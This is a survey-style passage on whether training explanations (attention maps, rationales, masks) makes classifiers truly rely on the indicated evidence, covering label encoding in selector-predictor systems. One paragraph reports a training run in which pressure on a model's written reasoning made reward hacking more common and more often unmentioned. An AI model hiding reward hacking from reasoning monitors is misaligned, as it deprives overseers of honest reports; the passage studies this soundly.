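
The classifier, a transformer related to BERT, labels film reviews as positive or negative. It was trained on 6,920 single sentences, and a published heuristic supplied the marked words. The explanation loss, L_expl, is the average absolute difference between the map's scores and the rationale.

Ferreira and colleagues penalised three kinds of map, each in a separate set of classifiers:

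- *Top-layer attention* uses the weights with which the last layer mixes the tokens into the summary that the classifier reads.
- *Attention rollout* combines the attention weights of all the layers.
- *Input times gradient* multiplies each input value by its gradient.

They used two further methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for checking. Both trace each word's contribution through the whole network, accounting for the attention weights and the size of the vectors that attention mixes. DecompX also covers the parts of each layer that process tokens separately, and has versions with and without the final classification layer.

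The table shows how well each map agreed with the marked words, measured by AUC in per cent and averaged over 15 training runs. The AUC here is the chance that a map scores a random marked word above a random unmarked one, so guessing gives 50. In the rows labelled "added", the penalty was an ordinary extra term in the loss. In the rows labelled "forced", training had to bring the explanation loss close to the lowest value it could reach.

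| Penalised map | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | DecompX without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention, added | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, added | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Input times gradient, added | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
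| Top-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, forced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Input times gradient, forced | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Adding a penalty on top-layer attention raised that map's agreement from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement for four of the five other maps changed by 0.3 points or less. The fifth, ALTI, rose from 59.0 to 64.5, which is more than variation between runs would explain. But ALTI's calculation includes the top layer, so a change there could account for at least part of the rise. A researcher who looked only at the penalised map would have concluded that the classifier had learned to use the marked words.

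### How the change stayed in the top layer

Ferreira and colleagues also used attention and DecompX to measure how well each layer agreed with the marked words. The penalty on top-layer attention improved agreement only in that layer. This is possible because the lower layers have already mixed information from different words, just as an image model's lower layers mix background into an object's features before a late mask.

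Suppose a sentence contains the marked word "superb" and the name of a director whose films reviewers usually like. The name is a shortcut. The lower layers have copied so much of it that the vector at the position of "superb" is 20% "superb" and 80% the name, while the vector at the name's own position is all name. If the top layer gives these two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its attention map is almost entirely on "superb". The target is 1 for "superb" and 0 for the name, so the explanation loss is only 0.1. But the share of each word in what the classifier reads is

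"superb": 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18

name: 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.82

Attention rollout does this multiplication for the whole network. In each layer it averages the attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, because a token also carries its own vector forward unchanged, and then multiplies the layers together:

R = (½A_L + ½I) · … · (½A₂ + ½I) · (½A₁ + ½I)

In the example, a map with scores of 0.18 and 0.82 has an explanation loss of 0.82. Shifting the last layer's weights further towards "superb" can lower the loss only to 0.8, so training has to reduce the mixing in the lower layers to lower it further.

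The two penalties therefore have different gradients. Ferreira and colleagues write the rollout map at one layer as a function of the map at the layer below, so its derivative includes the derivatives of the maps at all lower layers. The derivative of top-layer attention doesn't include these terms. The lower layers still receive some gradient, since the top layer computes its weights from their output, but the penalty has no term for how they have mixed the words.

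### Forcing the whole network to comply

When Ferreira and colleagues added a penalty on rollout to the loss, agreement rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, although the network could reach 89.4 when trained on the explanation loss alone. They had chosen λ from 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 by the classification loss, which favours settings that leave classification undisturbed. With larger values, up to 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum but the classification loss rose. It rose less for top-layer attention, which involves only one layer, than for rollout.

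They then changed the training problem to

minimise L_class subject to L_expl ≤ b

with b close to the lowest explanation loss that a network reached when it trained on nothing else. In practice, the penalty's weight adjusts during training according to whether the condition holds.

With top-layer attention, even this stricter requirement did not change the DecompX maps. With rollout, every map changed. DecompX without the classification layer rose from 57.5 to 81.3, ALTI rose from 59.0 to 87.9, and the layer-by-layer measurements improved throughout the network. Neither DecompX nor ALTI was used in training, and the two had outperformed all the other methods in removal tests on the ordinary classifier. This is the study's strongest result for explanation penalties. Penalizing a map that covers the whole network, strictly enough, probably did make the classifier rely more on the marked words.

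It also made the classifier worse. The table gives the macro F1 score on new sentences from the same source and on four collections of longer reviews that the classifier was not trained on.

| Penalised map | Same source | Film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Top-layer attention, added | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, added | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
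| Top-layer attention, forced | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, forced | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input times gradient, forced | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Forcing rollout explanations to comply lowered scores by 1.4 to 3.3 points on every collection. The loss was larger with input times gradient, and only about one training run in three met both objectives, so Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra networks to collect 15. Some loss is understandable, since FRESH also lost the most on single sentences. But the classifiers that relied most on the marked words did worse on unfamiliar texts, although the usual argument for these penalties is that such reliance improves performance there.

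The added penalties improved performance on unfamiliar reviews, although the held-out maps suggest that the classifiers still relied on largely the same evidence. Of the three maps, top-layer attention gave the largest gain when penalized. The average on film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mostly because fewer runs turned out badly, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Ferreira and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which individual networks would do well on unfamiliar texts. Neither the F1 score on familiar sentences nor the plausibility of the maps, on familiar or unfamiliar texts, predicted this.

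These comparisons are all between maps and rationales. Nobody changed the unmarked words to see whether the penalised classifiers gave different answers, and Ferreira and colleagues ran their removal tests only on the ordinary classifier. Their conclusion that the classifier's evidence stayed the same therefore depends on ALTI and DecompX remaining accurate after training. They studied only one architecture and one task. Most of their checks on unfamiliar texts used only 50 annotated Yelp reviews, because ALTI and DecompX needed too much memory or time for the long film reviews.

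### Why forced compliance is not a restriction

A classifier that has met the condition on rollout still receives every word. The condition applies to the average over a set of texts, so individual texts can break it. An AUC of 81.3 means that DecompX still ranked an unmarked word above a marked one in almost a fifth of the pairs. Nothing enforces the condition on new texts. Agreement for rollout was 89.1 on familiar sentences, 69.4 on the Yelp reviews and 62.8 on the film reviews. For DecompX, agreement on Yelp rose from 60.3 to 67.9, about a third of the improvement on familiar sentences.

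Rollout also leaves out parts of the network, including the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. If "superb" has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of size 1, it contributes 0.9. If the director's name has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of size 20, it contributes 2, more than twice as much, but the map ranks it far lower. Training could in principle satisfy the condition by enlarging the vectors of unmarked words. The large change in DecompX, which does account for vector size, suggests that this was not the main effect of training, but it might happen in another network or a longer training run. With a selector and a predictor, the predictor cannot use the name once the mask has removed it, whatever its weights are.

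### Random regions that worked as well as relevant ones

If the added penalty on attention improved performance without changing the evidence, something else about the penalty must have helped, and an earlier dispute about visual question answering suggests what. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined HINT and SCR, two methods that had raised accuracy on a difficult test by eight to ten points. Both penalise a network when its gradients do not favour the picture regions that people consider relevant to the question.

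The sensitivity of an answer a to a region v is the sum of the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to the numbers that describe the region:

S(a, v) = Σⱼ ∂P(a)/∂vⱼ

HINT ranks the regions by this sensitivity and penalises the network if the order differs from a ranking based on human attention maps. SCR divides the regions into influential and non-influential ones and penalises the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It also penalises wrong answers that are more sensitive than the correct one to the most influential region. Because the sensitivity is a sum of derivatives, values of 0.3 and −0.3 cancel out and make an important region look irrelevant.

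The benchmark, VQA-CPv2, has different answer frequencies in training and testing. For yes/no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing. A network that guesses from the wording of the question therefore does badly. The ordinary network got 41.1% of the yes/no questions right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Shrestha and colleagues trained HINT towards human attention maps, reversed maps and random scores. The reversed maps replaced each score s with 1 − s, so the network learned to favour the regions people had ignored. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column is for networks trained and tested on VQAv2, where the answer frequencies are the same in training and testing. The last row is explained below.

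| Training | VQA-CPv2, all questions | Yes/no questions | Open questions | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, relevant regions | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| Penalty on every answer | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

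The gain was eight points whichever regions the network had learned to favour. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data also gave 48.1%, so the target did not have to stay the same. SCR scored 49.1% or 49.2% with every kind of target. The HINT networks also tended to get the same questions right. The network trained on relevant regions agreed with the other HINT networks (both right or both wrong) on about 90% of the questions, but with the ordinary network on only 84%.

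Almost all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. Accuracy on questions about numbers, which often require finding and counting objects, rose by less than two points under HINT. Accuracy on the training data fell by at least ten points. Shrestha and colleagues infer that the penalties disturbed what the network had learned about answer frequencies. Suppose 70% of the answers to some type of yes/no question are "no" in training and 30% in the test. A network that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test, and one that has lost this bias and answers "yes" and "no" equally often scores 50%, although neither uses the picture. On VQAv2, where the learned frequencies are still useful, the same penalties lowered accuracy by three to five points.

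To test this explanation, they designed a penalty that doesn't refer to regions at all:

L = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

P is the list of scores for all answers, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes/no prediction. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the correct answer's. With λ = 1, the best score for an answer that is right with probability t is t/2 instead of t. Applying this penalty to just 1% of the training examples gave 48.9%, slightly above HINT with human attention maps.

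Halving every score would leave the same answer in first place, so the formula alone doesn't explain the gain. The effect must depend on how the scores change during fine-tuning, which Shrestha and colleagues did not trace. The result still shows that a penalty with no information about the picture can match one based on human annotations.

Training on the correct targets did affect the maps. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often a network answered correctly when the region its answer was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant. This happened least often after training on relevant regions, but still in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with relevant regions and to about 0.05 with random ones. Both measures use the same gradients that the penalty had trained, so they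 provide little evidence of what the networks used.

SCR may also get a small real benefit from training on relevant regions. On open questions, where guessing from the wording helps less, accuracy was 48.0% with relevant regions, 46.4% with irrelevant ones and 45.1% with random ones. Total accuracy was equal because the networks trained on irrelevant or random regions did better on yes/no questions.

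Shrestha and colleagues studied one old network and two old penalties, and they still considered it worthwhile to train networks to use the right regions. Their lasting contribution is the control, which replaces the annotations with random targets. This keeps the form and strength of a penalty but removes its information, so any gain that remains cannot be due to the annotations. VisFIS later passed this test, because its accuracy with random annotations fell below that of ordinary training. Ferreira and colleagues did not train a classifier towards randomly marked words. That would show whether the better results on unfamiliar reviews depended on which words people had marked, or whether almost any mild pressure on the attention weights would have prevented the bad runs.

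### Tests that require the right part of the picture

Later work has made the relation between grounding and accuracy clearer. Grounding, in this literature, means that a network bases its answer on the parts of the picture that are relevant to the question. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that the relation had looked so erratic because the usual tests do not require grounding. They state what an ideal test would require as a logical implication:

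correct answer → correct reasoning and correct grounding

On such a test, a network could answer correctly only when it is grounded, so its accuracy could never exceed the share of questions on which it is grounded. Better grounding might not raise accuracy, however, because a network can find the right object and still answer incorrectly.

Reich and Schultz checked four tests with shifted answer frequencies, including VQA-CPv2 and two that Ying and colleagues introduced with VisFIS. None came close to the ideal. On one of the VisFIS tests, the network that Shrestha and colleagues used answered 44.6% of the questions correctly but was grounded on only 23.5%. Two thirds of its correct answers were ungrounded, compared with 71% on familiar data. A newer transformer was more accurate, at 53.5%, but had an equally large proportion of ungrounded answers. Higher accuracy on these tests is therefore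 weak evidence that a penalty has improved grounding, even if the penalty passes the control with random targets.

Reich and Schultz then built a test that is much harder to pass without grounding. The test represents each picture as a list of objects, with numbers that encode each object's name, attributes and position. When the answer to a question is an object's name, they change the object but not the question. If the answer was "cat", for example, they change the object's description to that of a dog or a bird. The correct answer changes too, so the wording of the question no longer favours it.

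Four trained networks answered 40% to 43% of the original questions correctly, but only 14% to 21% of the changed ones. A fifth system, which looks up objects by following rules instead of learning from examples, reached 81%. Only 4% to 6% of all the questions received correct but ungrounded answers, so this test comes much closer to the ideal.

Reich and Schultz also improved the results by correcting the object descriptions in the training data so that they always included the relevant information. In ordinary training, these descriptions come from an automatic detector and are often wrong, so the description of the relevant object may not match the answer. The table shows the effect on the changed questions, in per cent.

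| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, corrected inputs | Grounded, ordinary training | Grounded, corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 16.3 | 64.4 | 27.3 | 66.3 |
| LXMERT | 13.8 | 58.7 | 18.9 | 57.0 |
| MMN | 21.1 | 59.9 | 27.0 | 57.9 |
| MAC | 15.8 | 63.9 | 21.6 | 64.5 |

Accuracy and grounding rose together, and accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. The correction did not change how often each answer appears in the training data, so Shrestha and colleagues' explanation for HINT does not apply here. Part of the gain may come from a closer match between training and test, since both now contain descriptions that agree with the answer. Descriptions produced by a real detector from photographs would agree with the answer less reliably.

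As with the pictures of clothing, changing the network's training inputs had a large effect on its behaviour, without any penalty on a map. The result also suggests another reason why HINT and SCR achieved so little grounding. If the detector has described a cat as a cushion, a penalty that correctly directs the network to the cat's region still leads it to use the wrong information.

### Pressure on written reasoning

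Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and training can put pressure on this text as it can on a map. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking (gaming the task to score well) became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of it in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline. As with top-layer attention, training improved the look of the explanation without improving the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. But a map is calculated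 from the network and does not influence its prediction, whereas a model uses its written reasoning to produce an answer, so a penalty on the text can also change the answer. The pressure in Google's run also seems to have made the model less likely to mention its hacks, while a penalty on a map usually encourages attention to particular evidence. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward accuracy instead. They insert a word or phrase into a question, see whether the model's answer changes, and reward an explanation that mentions the insertion only if the answer changes. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, but training on one kind of insertion carried over only weakly, or not at all, to another.

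## Whether a restricted predictor relies on the content of the region

When the mask is fixed, hidden input cannot affect a restricted predictor's output. But the selector reads the whole input and can change the mask, so the predictor can use the mask itself as a signal.

Suppose a system sorts photographs of dogs and cats, and its selector may pass on only one pixel. The top-left and top-right pixels are always background grey, with a value of 0.5. The selector determines the class from the whole picture, then passes on the top-left pixel for a dog and the top-right pixel for a cat. Every other pixel becomes 0.

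| Picture | What the predictor receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 at the top left, 0 elsewhere | dog |
| Cat | 0.5 at the top right, 0 elsewhere | cat |

The predictor only has to check which corner is not zero. It would give the same answer whether the pixel's value was 0.2 or 0.9, so it does not rely on the content of the region, yet the formal guarantee still holds. This is label encoding, in which the selector conveys the answer through its choice of parts rather than their content.

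Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes a code that is harder to spot than a dot in an empty corner. A sentiment model gives a text a score of 1 if it contains "very good", −0.8 if it contains "not good" and 0.8 if it contains only "good". Its selector shows "very" in the first case, "not" in the second and "good" in the third. In the first two cases the score depends on "good", but the reader doesn't see that word. Camburu suggests running the whole system again on the selected part alone. "Very" on its own matches none of the three phrases, so the score drops from 1 to 0, which exposes the code. The check takes little compute, but a lone word is also unfamiliar input, which could change the output of a system that uses no such code.

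A selector can also leak information through what it hides, as *Hide&Seek* describes. Suppose the result of a blood test determines a diagnosis, and the selector shows the result only when it is abnormal. The predictor can then infer a normal result from the blank, and every healthy patient gets an empty explanation.

### One pixel for ten digits

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found such codes in systems that train the selector and predictor together. One of these, L2X, selects a fixed number of features from each input. They trained it on MNIST with limits from 1 to 200 pixels and kept the smallest limit that left accuracy within 5% of a network given the whole image. That limit was one pixel, with which L2X reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the full image. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well, so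 the predictor must have used the pixel's position.

They also prove that joint training rewards such a code. Suppose the input determines the class with certainty, there are no more classes than features, and the training penalty grows with the number of selected features. Then the best possible solution selects at most one feature from each input.

The proof constructs the code by assigning a different feature to each class. The selector works out the class and shows the predictor the feature assigned to it, and the predictor looks up which class that feature stands for. Its predictions are perfect, so selecting more features could only increase the penalty. Identifying one of K classes requires log₂ K bits, and the choice of a single feature from D can supply up to log₂ D bits. For MNIST, these values are 3.3 and 9.6 bits.

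This can happen even when the class is uncertain. A selector that may show up to two of the 784 pixels has 307,721 possible masks, and each can stand for a different set of class probabilities. However, the lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find. INVASE, a similar system with a penalty on the number of features, selected much the same pixels for every digit.

### Features that decide which evidence counts

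Joint training can also leave out a feature that matters for every prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. If its level is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the patient's risk of dying, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can give the predictor the heart scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others, without ever including the troponin level.

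*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) shows why with a small example. Three inputs, a, b and c, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When c is 1, the label equals a in 90% of cases, and when c is 0, it equals b in 90% of cases. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

A predictor trained with this selector learns that the feature it is shown gives the correct label 90% of the time. Showing c as well would not improve the prediction, because the choice between a and b already reveals c, so even a tiny penalty on the number of features leads the system to omit it. When a is shown, the explanation suggests that only a matters, although the same value of a would reveal nothing about the label if c were 0.

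Jethani and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some features only decide which others determine the label. They tested it on three artificial datasets, each with 11 features, one of which had this role. L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. INVASE would never select it at the optimum, so they attribute the cases where it did to incomplete training.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

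Their remedy is to train a predictor on masks that carry no information about the class. For each training example, an independent coin flip decides whether to show or hide each feature. A network called EVAL-X then learns to maximise the average of

log q(y | visible features)

where q is the probability it gives to the correct label y. Since the masks are random, EVAL-X can learn only from the visible values. With enough data and training, it gives the true probability of each class for any subset of features. To evaluate a selector, researchers pass its selections to EVAL-X and see how well EVAL-X predicts the label. In the example with dogs and cats, it would give each class a probability of 0.5, because a grey corner looks the same in both. ROAR cannot do this job, because its retrained model can learn the code.

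REAL-X uses the same idea to build an explainable classifier. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, and its selector learns to pick a few features from which that predictor can identify the class. Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, a control that uses the same optimisation method but trains the predictor and selector together. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST.

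| System | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The accuracy of L2X's selections fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing when measured with EVAL-X. REAL-X did far better than the control, so its advantage comes from the random masks rather than the optimisation method.

REAL-X still lost seven points, although its own predictor and EVAL-X had learned the same task. If both had learned it perfectly, their accuracies would have been equal. The selector had probably learned to make selections that exploit its own predictor's errors. Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case where an evaluator wrongly outputs "1" whenever it is shown one noise feature and "0" whenever it is shown another. A selector that reveals whichever feature produces the right answer gets a perfect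 score by showing only noise.

Such errors are most likely for very small selections. Random masks show about half of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and almost never fewer than 350, so neither REAL-X's predictor nor EVAL-X is trained on single pixels. This may partly explain the 11.4% for L2X, though no evaluator could do much better with one background pixel.

The same pattern appeared on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists also ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best system's was 2.29. The rankings measure plausibility, so they do not show what the predictor used.

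On the artificial datasets, REAL-X always selected the feature that decides which others matter. Irrelevant features made up 3% to 11% of its selections, compared with 1% to 3% of INVASE's.

### A formal definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding by comparing two probabilities. Let v be the selected features and x(v) their values. A selection encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

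P(y | x(v), the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x(v))

In other words, the selector's choice of these features gives information about the label that their values do not. In the example with the grey corners, the probability of a dog is 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. In the example with a, b and c, the probability that the label equals a is 0.9 on the left and 0.7 on the right, the average of 0.9 when c is 1 and 0.5 when c is 0. A selector that always shows the same region cannot encode anything.

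They then prove that if the EVAL-X score is the average log-probability of the correct label, a selection with the best possible score does not encode. But a selection that encodes can still score higher than one that doesn't, as in the same example.

| What the selector shows | Score (higher is better) | Encodes |
|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b depending on c | −0.33 | no |
| a or b depending on c | −0.44 | yes |
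| Always a | −0.61 | no |
| Always c | −0.69 | no |

If the selector may show only one feature, the first row is not available and the encoding selection has the best score. REAL-X has the same weakness because its selector is trained towards this score. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in two simulations like this one, its choice matched the encoding selection on at least 80% of inputs. They also tested it on pictures made of four patches, in which a colour decides which of two animal photographs gives the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X produced the encoding selection for every picture.

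A penalty on the number of features can have the same effect as a fixed limit. Showing c as well raises the score by 0.12, so REAL-X would omit c if the penalty per feature were higher than 0.12. Its perfect record on the artificial datasets of Jethani and colleagues therefore depended partly on the penalty being low enough.

In this case the predictor does not read the mask. When it is shown that a is 1, it gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, which is correct given that value alone, but it is right 90% of the time. The extra accuracy comes from the selector, which used c without showing it to the predictor. Accuracy can't be used to detect this, because a predictor that also sees c is right 90% of the time too. The accuracy figures that Jethani and colleagues report have the same limitation, so researchers should also compare log-probabilities.

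Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · I(selection; label | selected values)

The last term is the mutual information between the selection and the label once the selected values are known. It is zero if the selection does not encode. They prove that, for any encoding selection and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks the non-encoding one higher. But the weaker the code, the larger α may have to be, so no single value is certain to work for all selections. The mutual information also has to be estimated with trained models, and α multiplies their errors. With α set to 20, the score correctly separated all the selections they built as tests.

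They also used STRIPE-X on Llama 3, a language model, which had to judge the sentiment of short reviews and list every word it had relied on. One review began "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", and a second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the adjectives. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest possible score for a selection that doesn't encode.

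### Why a true highlight can still mislead

Another remedy, used in FRESH, is to train the model that scores the words separately from the final classifier, so that training doesn't reward the scoring model for developing a code the classifier can read. But the classifier can still learn any pattern in the extracts that happens to predict the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such patterns by training a network to predict each system's decision from the mask alone, without any words. On news topics, where guessing gives 25%, it correctly predicted 41.4% of the decisions by Lei and colleagues' system and 35.4% of FRESH's. On long film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, it reached 69.1% and 54.2%. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the pattern. The mask is as long as the text, so review length could account for some of the result. Because FRESH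 deletes the unselected words, its classifier never receives the mask.

The predictor does see which words remain, and this selection can also encode the class. For example, a selector could include commas for one class and full stops for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the decisions from the length of the highlight and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. For Lei and colleagues' system, their predictions were correct for 57.8% of the film reviews, compared with 51.2% when the counts came from the full text. For FRESH, the figure was 52.5%, only slightly higher than with the full text.

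A highlight can mislead even if the predictor reads it in the ordinary way. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a favourable review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer is disappointed only that the film is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, but it has also learned from human rationales, which avoid such words. It therefore shows the predictor only the word "disappointed", and the predictor gives a negative verdict. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse that verdict. The predictor did rely on "disappointed", but a reader would wrongly conclude that the system had merely misunderstood the word.

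Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a system that appears to select first and predict afterwards may predict, select and then predict again. The guarantee covers only the final prediction. Training the predictor on random masks would make its prediction from "disappointed" less confident, since the word also appears in phrases such as "not disappointed". But the selector could still predict the label first and then choose the word that best supports it.

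Selecting support for one class also exaggerates how certain the evidence is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a hospital note saying that a patient denies chest pain. The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, but hiding the word "denies" could make that chance look like 80%. They prove that selections made with knowledge of the true label can appear to predict it better than the whole input does. Selections based only on the input cannot do so on average, though they can exaggerate the certainty in individual cases. If a selection predicts the label better than the full input does, researchers should check whether the selector had access to the label.

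In Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution, a predictor first classifies the full text, and a selector then looks for a highlight from which the same predictor reaches the same decision. The selector cannot influence the original decision, and accuracy does not suffer. But because the predictor has read the full text, that decision may rely on evidence outside the highlight.

### Soft masks and matched noise

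The systems described so far hide the unselected values completely, so the selector can pass on information about them only through a code. The noise masks of Formby and colleagues also leak hidden information directly, through the dimmed pixels and through the mean and spread of the noise. Simple examples show that a classifier could make good use of both leaks.

Suppose a shortcut is a square 22 pixels wide that is either black (0) or white (1), and the mask value there is 0.1. The classifier's input then differs by 0.1 between black and white squares. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, its contribution at each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Averaging over the square's 484 pixels reduces this to about 0.01, a tenth of the difference. A convolutional network can easily compute this average, so the classifier could distinguish black squares from white ones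 almost perfectly even though the mask is nearly black there.

Soft masks also give the selector more ways to encode the class, since it can vary the mask values as well as the selected area. For example, it could set the background to 0.10 for one class and 0.15 for another, and the two masks would look the same to a person.

The noise can reveal just as much about the hidden region, because its mean is that of the whole image. Suppose half of a photograph shows a bird and the mask completely hides the other half. If the hidden half is water instead of land, its average blue value may be 0.2 higher, which raises the mean of the whole image, and so of the noise, by 0.1. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the hidden half contains about 25,000 pixels of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of its average is about 0.25 / √25,000 ≈ 0.0016. The shift is about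 60 times larger, so the classifier could tell water from land by the colour of the noise. This assumes a separate mean for each colour channel. If all three channels share a single mean, the noise reveals only the overall brightness.

Formby and colleagues did not test for either leak. Accuracy with their masks was eight points lower when ImageNet objects had new backgrounds. The leaks may have contributed to this drop, as may masks that kept part of the background or the artificial look of the pasted objects. One could test whether the leaks contributed by training a second version with binary masks and noise that has the same mean for every image, then checking whether the drop shrinks.

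### Exchanging the content and the mask

A direct way to check for label encoding is to vary the picture and the mask separately. Researchers take a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, along with the mask that the selector produced for each, and show the predictor all four combinations of picture and mask.

| Content | Mask | Predictor that uses the content | Predictor that uses the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
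| dog | from the dog picture | dog | dog |
| cat | from the dog picture | cat | dog |
| dog | from the cat picture | dog | cat |
| cat | from the cat picture | cat | cat |

Compared with the first row, the second row changes the content but keeps the mask, while the third changes the mask but keeps the picture. The two kinds of predictor give the same answers on the ordinary inputs in the first and last rows, so ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish them. Repeating the exchange over many pairs shows how often the prediction follows the mask. The prediction should follow the mask nearly every time for the single-pixel version of L2X.

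The borrowed mask must show a useful part of the other picture, so the paired pictures should have their objects in similar places. If the mask misses the object, a predictor that uses the content should become less confident, while one that uses the mask will still predict the class of the picture the mask came from. Some predictions might also change only because the combination of mask and picture is unfamiliar. Exchanging masks between two pictures of the same class shows how often that happens.

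Sensible selections can fail this check too, because the predictor might recognise an object, such as a handwritten 7, from the outline of the mask. Using rectangles of a fixed size would remove the outline, but their position could still convey information. Limiting the number of possible masks limits what any code can convey, because a choice among n masks carries at most log₂ n bits. With four masks, a selector can convey at most two bits, which is too few to distinguish ten digits but more than enough to tell dogs from cats.

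The exchange tests only the predictor, so the system in the example about Iran would pass it. To test the selector, researchers can keep the selected words, change the hidden ones and run the whole system again. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the verdict, the verdict depends on a word that the explanation left out.

When a predictor is restricted by a binary mask and a fill that does not depend on the image, hidden content can affect its prediction only through the choice of mask. The information that choice conveys can range from none, if the mask never changes, to practically the whole answer, as with L2X on MNIST. Anyone who wants to rely on the selected region as an explanation therefore has to measure this effect in both the predictor and the selector.
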